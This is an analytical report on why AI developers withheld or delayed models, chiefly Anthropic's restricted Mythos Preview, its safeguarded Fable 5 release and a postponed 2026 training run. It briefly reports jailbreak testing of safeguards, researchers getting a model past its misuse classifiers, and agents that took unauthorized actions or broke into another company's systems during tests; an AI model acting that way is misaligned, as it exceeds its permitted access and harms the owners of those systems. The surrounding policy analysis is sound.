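The election explains the start of the delay better than its length. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to avoid a scandal before the US vote in November 2024, it could have opened the feature early in 2025, but it waited until December. Adding a speaker check fits the safety explanation, since OpenAI had named that condition in advance, but it could also have wanted a recorded statement of consent for legal reasons.

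Messages from March 2024 would show whether the objections that changed OpenAI's plan were about fraud victims, lawsuits or poor recordings. Its decisions about who is eligible could be just as informative. If OpenAI turns away large customers with easily misused products and accepts small charities that help patients speak, safety is probably the main reason for the limit. If it accepts nearly every company that spends enough, the limit is mostly a sales policy. OpenAI could let an outside auditor compare accepted and rejected applications without publishing any customer's name.

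## Claude Mythos Preview, restricted in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company said this was because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and attackers could do serious damage with that ability. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a public version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5.

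Outsiders had much better evidence about Mythos than they had about GPT-2, LaMDA or the early Claude at the same stage. A government institute tested it while it was still restricted, and software makers checked the flaws it found in their code. They confirmed much of what Anthropic said the model could do, but their results are weaker evidence of why Anthropic held it back.

### What Anthropic announced

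Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could also turn flaws into complete working attacks, and that this ability, which worried the company's testers more than finding flaws did, was a main reason for the limited rollout.

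Before letting staff use the model widely from February 24, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Staff then used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to an Anthropic risk report. In a survey, technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as working without AI. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model, but kept a tool that most of its competitors lacked.

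Anthropic shared the model through Project Glasswing with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were allowed to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse but did not block any, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers.

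Partners shared up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output (a token is a short word or part of one). That was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best public model in early June, which The Decoder listed at $5 and $25.

Anthropic also said in April that it wanted to offer models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, though it did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself. It said it would first test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model. Google never published such a condition for releasing LaMDA.

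For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published hash commitments, which will let outsiders confirm later that it had found them by April.

### What changed by June

On June 9, Anthropic released one new model as two products that differ in their safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

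| | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5, June | Mythos 5, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | About 50 organizations | Anyone | Glasswing partners |
| Requests about hacking | Monitored but not blocked | Opus 4.8 answers | Cyber safeguards lifted |
| Skill at hacking tasks | Far above Opus 4.6 | Similar to Opus 4.8 | Slightly above Mythos Preview |
| Price per million tokens read / written | $25 / $125 | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 |

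The skill comparisons come from Anthropic's tests. If the comparisons are right, the company decided in June that it could sell the rest of the model without the abilities it had withheld in April, not that those abilities were safe for everyone.

The timing of that decision is awkward. On May 22 Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. On June 2 it said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had "yet to develop" them. A week later it called them robust enough for a general release. But by its own account, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so some version of them must have existed on June 2. The company may have been waiting for the last results, or it may have lowered its standard to meet a launch date. It said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had doubled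 the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch, which makes fast progress more believable. Dated test results from the week after June 2 would show which explanation is right.

Anthropic published some results at launch. It had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that unlocks many kinds of blocked abilities, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first test.

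Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could find the same flaws, but still trained another classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, as Fortune (2026) reported and the commerce secretary confirmed.

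Anthropic was not exercising restraint during that shutdown. It objected publicly in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the same standard would halt nearly all new models if regulators applied it to every company. It has also coordinated wider access to Mythos 5 with the government, so outsiders can't attribute the limits since June to Anthropic alone. In October the company opened three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, and security professionals can apply for them.

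### What outsiders found when they tested it

The most useful independent test of Mythos Preview is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute gave the model exercises in which it had to break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

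Real attacks involve many such steps in a row, so the institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, which was already public.

The average probably understates the gap between the two models, since an attacker who stops halfway may have gained little. But ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

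The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In April the model failed a second simulation, of an industrial site, though Anthropic reported in May that the model had since solved that one too.

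The system card also reports that Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known software flaws from a description, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. But in a test on the Firefox browser, nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already fixed, and Anthropic had left out some of the browser's normal defenses. An outside tester also put the model in a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running programs, and it found no new way out.

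Companies that used the model on their own software were impressed. In its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in a new version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. These companies had early access that others wanted, which might make them generous in their assessments, but a company gains little by exaggerating the number of serious flaws in its own product.

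Partners' opinions about the release are weaker evidence than the bugs they fixed. Econdash reported that Jamie Dimon, JPMorganChase's chief executive, said broad access would be like giving "ballistic missiles to individuals". His bank had access that most of its competitors lacked, and a general release would have ended that advantage.

### Many flaws found, few fixed

Critics complained in April that Anthropic did not say how often Mythos mistook sound code for broken code. The May update partly addresses this complaint. Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 flaws, rating 6,202 high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were high or critical in severity.

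About one in eleven of the serious reports was therefore a false alarm, and the model often overstated the severity of real flaws. Even with these errors, the model is useful to defenders and dangerous in the hands of attackers. The same rates apply to the remaining reports only if the firms did not review the most convincing ones first.

Repairs went much more slowly. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, by its own count (Coopersmith, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, 2026). Only 97 had a fix, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of these projects depend on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Five months into the program, the security vendor VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, less than 1% of roughly 26,000 findings. More than 90% of the findings had not yet reached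 the software's maintainers. These counts probably leave out unannounced repairs and much of what partners fixed in their own products.

If the nine-week wait was meant to give defenders time to repair their software, it helped companies such as Mozilla far more than it helped volunteers. This doesn't contradict what Anthropic said in April, since its condition for a release was better safeguards, not a certain number of repairs. But it left the public heavily dependent after June on Fable's classifiers, and on how soon competitors would release similar models without such classifiers.

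At an event in May, Amodei put other American developers one to three months behind Mythos and Chinese models six to twelve months behind, according to SoftwareReviews' *Anthropic's "The Briefing"*. If he was right, withholding Mythos gave defenders only a short head start over the next American model. His estimate also suggests another reason for the June date, because a company that expects rivals to catch up soon loses more customers the longer it waits.

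### Danger, running costs and publicity

Anthropic says it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because the model was dangerous. Skeptics suspect that the model was too expensive to offer to everyone, or that Anthropic restricted it mainly to attract attention. These three explanations lead to different predictions, some of which came true.

| | Danger | Cost of serving the model | Publicity |
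|---|---|---|---|
| Price | No clear prediction, since serious attackers can pay | High at first, lower by the time of release. This happened | No clear prediction, though a high price can suggest quality |
| Access | Vetted defenders, for limited purposes. This happened | Whoever pays, with caps or a waiting list. This did not happen | Famous partners. This happened, but Anthropic also admitted 40 lesser-known organizations |
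| Timing | A wait until safeguards work. This happened, by Anthropic's account | A wait until enough chips arrive. This may have happened | An early, loud announcement, then a release while people still care. This happened |
| June release | A public version without the dangerous abilities. This happened | Every version open to all, within capacity limits. This happened for Fable 5 only | Every version open to all. This happened for Fable 5 only |

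The model's price is poor evidence that it was restricted because it was dangerous, since the price would not have kept serious criminals out. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network. At April's list prices, that many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, which an organized gang could afford.

The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is much more informative. They are the same underlying model at the same price, so they should cost about the same to run, yet Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anybody and restricted Mythos 5 to vetted users. Running costs can't explain that difference, but fear of misuse, fear of lawsuits, or government pressure can.

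This comparison shows more about June than about April. In April Anthropic had no safeguarded version to sell, and the model it had was priced two and a half times as high. A chip shortage might have kept that model from the public even if it had been harmless.

### How much computing power Mythos needed

Amodei has answered the suspicion about cost by saying that Mythos used a "very tiny fraction" of the company's computing power. That alone does little to settle the question, because a model that only about 50 organizations may use will take up a small share of a company's chips even if it is expensive to run. In a hypothetical case where Glasswing partners used 0.5% of Anthropic's chips and a public launch would have brought 100 times as much use, the public version would have needed half of the company's chips.

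Anthropic was short of chips that spring. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, Amodei said the company had planned for its computing needs to grow tenfold in a year. But its revenue more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace equivalent to about 80-fold growth over a full year. He thought a company in that position could get the chips it needed, but that "it might just take a month or two". Anthropic waited about two months before releasing Fable 5. It initially included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks, and said it would extend that period if it had the capacity.

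The June launch also shows that when Anthropic is willing to sell a model in short supply, it charges for each token and limits what subscribers can use. It could have done the same in April by offering Mythos Preview to any business at $25 and $125, with a cap on use. Instead, it chose partners by what software they maintained and told them what they could use the model for. A chip shortage alone does not explain those rules.

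In the same interview, according to its published summary, Amodei said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. Whether it did depends partly on his claim about computing power, since a company loses sales by withholding a model only if it could have served the customers. If Anthropic had no spare computing power, the restriction cost it little and is weaker evidence of concern for safety.

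Outsiders can't calculate the running cost. *Behold Mythos!*, an overview from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size and design of the June model as undisclosed. Prices are a poor guide to cost because they include an unknown profit margin. The 60% price cut between April and June might mean that the new model was cheaper to run, or only that Anthropic accepted a smaller margin.

Anthropic has the data that would test Amodei's claim. An auditor would need to know how many chip-hours Mythos Preview used per million tokens, what share of the company's chips it used each week (with staff use counted separately), and how much capacity was free in early April. The most useful document would be a forecast of public demand made before April 7. If it shows Anthropic could have served paying businesses in April, cost was not decisive. If it shows Anthropic could not have, danger and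 cost would each have been enough to prevent a general release, and the auditor would have to find out what managers would have done with more chips.

### "Scare, hype, release"

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, thinks the June release showed that the April warning was marketing. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he described a routine of "scare, hype, release" that he says the same people have followed for seven years. Amodei and Jack Clark were at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, and Marcus points out that their names are on that announcement. He adds that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the warning, and that the public release came just as companies were starting to limit their spending on AI.

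Marcus also notes that the world has not ended. This is weak evidence against Anthropic's claim, for the same reason that the lack of misuse was weak evidence about GPT-2.

The best answer to Marcus is that Anthropic never gave the public the hacking ability it had warned about. He writes that it "tacked some guardrails on", but those guardrails reduced the public model's hacking ability to roughly that of Opus 4.8 and annoyed paying customers. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model. Anthropic also sent most biology and chemistry questions to that model and required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. If Anthropic had only wanted attention,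 it could have had it in April without imposing these restrictions on its customers in June.

The comparison with GPT-2 also leaves out how specific Anthropic's warning was. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI was taking a general precaution in 2019 with a model nobody understood, whereas Anthropic could point to specific software flaws. Mowshowitz overstates the risk in suggesting that the model would have given attackers ways into nearly all the world's software, since the outside tests showed clear limits. But software makers could check the flaws, and many turned out to be real.

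Marcus is still right about the incentives. A bank that reads Mythos found a flaw experts had missed for 27 years has reason to worry and to buy from Anthropic. Anthropic gains from the warning even if it is entirely true, so the gain doesn't show that the warning was insincere.

### Why the tests don't settle the motive

Mythos Preview certainly exists, and there is good evidence of its abilities, at least against weakly defended systems. Documents from the day of the announcement record Anthropic's decision to restrict it. Waiting has helped partners that fixed their own products, but it has helped open-source software only a little so far. It is uncertain whether Anthropic could have served the model widely in April.

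Danger is the best single explanation for the whole sequence, mainly because Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted while selling the same model with safeguards to everyone. But it is not certain that danger was the deciding reason in April, and more tests of the model's abilities would not settle the question. A model that is very good at hacking is dangerous, attracts attention and may well be expensive to run, so all three explanations predict the strong abilities that the AI Security Institute found.

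The tests could have hurt Anthropic's claim much more than they could help it. If Mythos had done no better than Opus 4.6, danger would no longer have been a credible reason for the restriction, and Marcus would have had a much stronger case. The good results rule out the crudest version of his charge, that Anthropic invented the danger. But it remains possible that Anthropic had a dangerous model, too few chips and a chance for good publicity, and would have held the model back for any one of those reasons.

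## Anthropic's delayed training run of late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company mainly wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, which is how well its behavior matches what people intend. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic might wait longer if it had not made enough progress by January.

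Anthropic claims that it would have started the training run in November if it had not raised its safety standard. Because training had not begun, there was no model to test, unlike with GPT-2, LaMDA, the early Claude, Voice Engine and Mythos, which all existed when their developers held them back.

### Delayed training and paused releases

Many news reports mistakenly described a delayed release instead of delayed training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic was delaying the public release of its latest model, and the headline of Nolan's article in Fortune also referred to a release. The Associated Press correctly reported a training delay in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*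 (Rojas, 2026) pointed out that the models customers were already using stayed available.

The mistake is understandable, because Amodei made two other claims of restraint in the same essay. He wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its classifiers for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. He also wrote that the company had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The headline of Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, accurately describes the paused releases, which are separate from the training run.

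The paused releases and the limit on staff use would be easier to check than the training delay, since both involve models that exist. Anthropic could let outsiders run those models and try to get past the classifiers. Outsiders can check the training delay only by examining plans, people and chips.

Delaying training makes sense as a precaution against theft. A thief who copies the weights partway through pretraining gets a partly trained model, so the security has to be ready before the run starts. Withholding the finished model from customers would not prevent this. The case for delaying training to improve alignment is less clear, because developers do much of that work after pretraining.

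### Whether the prospectus describes the same delay

On October 26, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that a company publishes for investors before selling shares to the public. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), Anthropic reported there that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to make its weights harder to steal and to protect its intellectual property. Anthropic did not name the model or give dates.

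Anthropic made at least four public statements in 2026 about pausing or delaying training.

| Statement | What Anthropic delayed or paused | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post, around September 1 | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| Prospectus, October 26 | Pretraining of a new frontier model | More than a month | Protection against theft |
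| Spokesperson's reply to Axios, November 24 | Pretraining of "a recent model", in Axios's words | Not reported | More security |
| Amodei's essay, November 30 | Pretraining of "our next model" | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security of the weights and alignment |

The prospectus and the essay could describe the same delay. "More than a month" is compatible with "at least six weeks", and both statements mention protecting model weights. A company about to sell shares would also have reason to tell investors that it was postponing its next big training run.

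The dates fit a single delay less well. A run planned for November could not already have been late on October 26, but press accounts of the prospectus describe the delay in the past tense. "A recent model" is also an odd description of a model whose training has not begun, though the phrase may be the reporter's. The wording fits two separate delays slightly better than one. Anthropic could settle the question by naming the model the prospectus refers to or giving the date of its delay.

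If there was only one delay, Anthropic gave investors a narrower reason for it than it gave the public a month later. Protecting weights from theft is a safety measure, but any company would also do it to protect a valuable asset. If there were two delays, Anthropic has postponed training for security more than once, which is harder to explain as a convenient gap in the schedule. The prospectus is more trustworthy than the essay on the points it covers, because a company can be held legally liable for misleading investors in a prospectus.

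### The pauses of summer 2026

The pause described in the September blog post was probably separate from the November delay, since the pause followed incidents and Amodei said that the delay did not. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in one of the incidents Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test.

OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Nolan dates this pause to August, but it may have begun earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on July 30 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

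The evidence for another OpenAI pause in September is thin. A commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks in the autumn, but gave no source. The dated reports support a pause only in July or August.

Both summer pauses followed incidents that involved outsiders, Hugging Face in one case and a government institute in the other, so people could see why a company might stop, even if they couldn't see whether it had. The November delay is harder to verify because no known event explains its timing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

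### What outsiders could check

| Question | What Anthropic has disclosed | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| When was the run due to start? | November | A dated training plan from before the decision |
| What are the chips doing instead? | Amodei's paragraph on the delay does not mention them | Records of chip use from November to January |
| Did staff really move to safety work? | Dozens have moved, and more than 100 others are moving | Staff lists by team, before the delay and months after it |
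| Does a new model wait 14 days before helping to build the next? | Anthropic will try this as an experiment | A dated fingerprint of each model and a log of its first uses |

Naming only the months leaves the length of the delay unclear. A run moved from November 20 to January 1 would be six weeks late, while one moved from November 1 to January 31 would be 13 weeks late. In the first case, the run would have been ten days behind schedule when Amodei published his essay, and most of the promised delay would not yet have happened.

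When the original plan was made also matters, since large projects often slip. Suppose managers had planned in the spring to start in November, but by October they knew the training data would not be ready until mid-December. Safety would then explain only the last few weeks of the delay, though Amodei's statement about moving the run from November to January would still be true. The best record would be the last schedule that managers approved before anyone proposed waiting for safety reasons, which embedded evaluators could ask to see.

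EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay applies to pretraining this one model, not to all of Anthropic's research and development. The company could use the freed chips to serve customers, run smaller experiments or continue training models that had already finished pretraining. It gives up much less if the chips are used this way than if they sit idle. Idle chips would be strong evidence that Anthropic was giving something up, but they would not make anyone safer. An auditor should therefore check what the chips are being used for as well as how many are in use.

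Anthropic's claim about staff transfers is probably its easiest to confirm, because hundreds of employees would know if the transfers had not happened. Nolan reported that Amodei said dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were now leaving the teams that build Anthropic's models. Outsiders would need to know the size of those teams to judge how much the transfers matter, since losing 100 people is far more serious for a group of 300 than for a group of 2,000.

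Pretraining staff have less to do while no large run is under way, so lending them to other teams for six weeks would be a small sacrifice. Amodei said the first group had moved indefinitely, which would be a bigger one if true. The time to check whether they have stayed is the spring of 2027, when the delayed run should be well under way and its managers will want their best people back.

The 14-day wait is a shorter version of one that Amodei proposes to require by law. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Amodei wants to keep AI systems from building ever better successors faster than people can check them.

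annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had described a way to check such a wait about three weeks before the essay. While training a model, a developer saves copies of its weights, called checkpoints. It would send an auditor a hash of a checkpoint, the short fingerprint used in a hash commitment, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The hash would fix the start date, but it could not show that researchers had left the checkpoint alone in the meantime, so the auditor would also need records of who used it.

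### Reasons why waiting may have been cheap

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduced Amodei's paragraph on LessWrong. A commenter, Archimedes, suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to use its time and chips for their later training. The gap before the next pretraining run would then be a normal part of the cycle that the company was describing as a pause.

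This explanation doesn't require Anthropic to have lied about its security work, since the company could have improved security during a gap that would have happened anyway. Amodei also wrote that the delay was "primarily" for security and alignment, which allows for other reasons.

Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that using the announcement as cover to keep racing would be so egregious that someone would blow the whistle. That is a good argument against a secret training run in December, which many employees would notice. It is a weaker argument against the possibility that the delay fell in a gap already in the schedule, because employees would see the company doing what it had announced, and only those who knew the original schedule would have anything to report.

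An Axios report from six days before the essay makes it more plausible that Anthropic gave up little by waiting. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, while others were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

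Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates. That is a large number for a report of this kind, and it makes outright invention unlikely. But readers can't tell how many sources had used the models themselves, how many worked at each company, or how many were repeating what colleagues had told them. People alarmed about a model are also more likely to call a reporter than people content with it.

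Published work supports part of the report. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other mathematical results. These proofs are good evidence that both companies had stronger models than the public could use. They don't show whether the models were too dangerous to release, since a model that is very good at mathematics may be unreleased because it is unfinished or expensive to run.

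In the replies Mills reported, neither company denied that such models existed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility started in training, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson gave the delay to pretraining as an example.

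If Anthropic already had stronger models that it could not sell until it had better classifiers, it had less to lose by postponing the next one, which would also have to wait. But the same facts would give Anthropic a sincere reason to slow down, because a developer struggling to control its current models should hesitate before training a stronger one. The Axios report therefore makes both explanations more likely and doesn't help much in choosing between them.

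Anthropic also had reasons to want credit for caution that month. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company, according to Nolan. These events would better explain Amodei's decision to publicize the delay than the company's decision to delay, since Anthropic had already mentioned a pretraining delay in October.

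The prospectus gives one reason to take the decision more seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as showing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI. A month later, Anthropic announced a unilateral six-week delay. Either it was willing to do more than it had told investors, or it thought six weeks was too short to matter.

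Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its decision forced by circumstances in ways outsiders can't easily see.

Anthropic's actions in January could help show whether it delayed the run for safety. A normal gap between runs ends when the chips, data and staff are ready. If they are ready and Anthropic still waits because its security has failed a test, the delay can no longer be explained as a normal gap. If the run starts on time, outsiders will learn much less, unless Anthropic also publishes the standard it set in the autumn and the results showing that it met that standard.

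### How much time six weeks buys

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be almost half its lead.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reached a much smaller figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in the group's computer model the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland and his colleagues thought the true effect was slightly larger.

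The estimate depends on Anthropic's other research continuing. Researchers who are waiting for a pretraining run can still look for better training methods, so the model they start in January may be better than the one they would have started in November. annawang similarly warns that delayed training creates an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of improved methods that developers can use all at once when training resumes. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, the effect would have been much larger.

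Lifland and his colleagues want AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible, so they have some reason to emphasize how little a short delay achieves, though they did not dismiss everything Anthropic announced. They estimated that a 14-day wait, if the company kept to it for every new model while AI progress accelerated, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

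The shorter wait has the larger effect because it applies repeatedly, while the pretraining delay happens once. It also slows the feedback loop in which new models are used for research. These results come from modeling events that nobody has seen, so the exact numbers of days deserve little trust. The difference between a single delay and a repeated one is more believable because it doesn't depend on precise figures.

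Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. The delay could make Anthropic's next product six weeks late, which matters a great deal if a competitor launches in the meantime, yet slow its progress toward much more powerful AI by only a few days. If most of the research carried on, Amodei can't count all six weeks as a loss in the race to build such systems.

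The estimate also leaves out the benefit that Amodei emphasized, which was time to protect the weights and improve alignment. It measures only the delay in dangerous capabilities, so readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic succeeded at either. If six weeks of work prevented a foreign government from stealing the next model, that would have improved safety far more than delaying dangerous capabilities by three days. To judge that benefit, outsiders would need to know which attacks Anthropic's security could withstand in November and when the run began.

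### The rise in the share price

Anthropic's shares rose 7% on the morning of the announcement. They had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, after a public offering that raised $81 billion. At first sight, the rise suggests that the delay made Anthropic's owners richer.

By a rough calculation, the direct cost of the delay was probably modest. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $7.75 billion for every six weeks. If a model that would raise sales by a fifth reached customers six weeks late, Anthropic would lose about $1.55 billion in revenue. The one-fifth increase is invented for illustration, and a model that won customers from rivals could be worth much more. Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the public offering, so it could easily afford the loss.

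But the opening price on one day is poor evidence of how the delay affected the value of the shares. Shares in a newly listed company can move several percent without any important news. Rumors had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, and the essay proposed laws that would slow down Anthropic's competitors, which investors may have liked. The shares would have risen by the same 7% if the delay had lowered their value by 2% and everything else had raised it by 9%.

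Share prices also respond only to surprises. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew that Anthropic had delayed a training run by more than a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported the disclosure on the day trading began, along with the company's warning that safety measures might slow its progress and reduce its revenue growth. Some investors may have feared a longer delay than the six weeks Amodei announced, and for them the announcement would have been good news even though the delay still cost money.

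A fairer test would subtract the movement of similar companies' shares that morning, follow the difference for several days, and compare the result with what happens when Anthropic announces other delays. Even then, as with the early Claude, the managers' motives depend on what they expected beforehand. An email or board paper written before the announcement, with a guess at how investors would react, would be better evidence than the share price.

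## What company records and later tests could prove

Anthropic could answer many questions about its delayed training run with a few files from the autumn of 2026. Any developer can keep files like these at little expense. Four kinds of evidence matter most: decision memos that state in advance what would lead to a release, saved copies of the model, logs of chip use and training runs, and hash commitments.

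Memos, saved models and logs support different parts of a claim of restraint.

| Part of the claim | Decision memo | Saved model | Logs of chips and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model existed and had the stated abilities | Weak: gives only the company's own test results | Strong: outsiders can run it | Show that a training run took place, not how capable the model was |
| The company could have released it | Good, if the memo covers faults and spare chips | Shows whether the model was finished | Show whether there were chips free to serve it |
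| The company decided not to | Strong | No help | Show that a planned run did not start, but not that anyone decided this |
| Safety was the decisive reason | Best available, if the release criteria came first | No help | Can rule out a chip shortage |
| Waiting reduced a risk | Gives only what managers expected | Some: testers can compare it with models already public | No help |

A hash commitment by itself shows only that a memo, a log or a file of weights already existed, in exactly its present form, on a certain date.

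### Release criteria written before the test

A useful memo lists the people who decided to hold back the model, the faults it still had, the chips available to run it, the sales the company expected to lose and the conditions for releasing it. The release conditions are the most valuable part, because safety was the deciding reason only if the company would have released the model had it been harmless.

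Suppose a company writes a memo on May 1 saying that it will release a model on July 15 if the model scores below 50 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and will otherwise wait. In June the model scores 60 and the company waits. Anyone who later reads the memo can see that the company had planned to release the model had it scored below 50. If the model had scored 40 and the company had waited anyway, the memo would show that the test was not the reason. The memo has to be written before the score is known, because managers who already know the score is 60 can set the limit at 50 or 70 to get the result they want.

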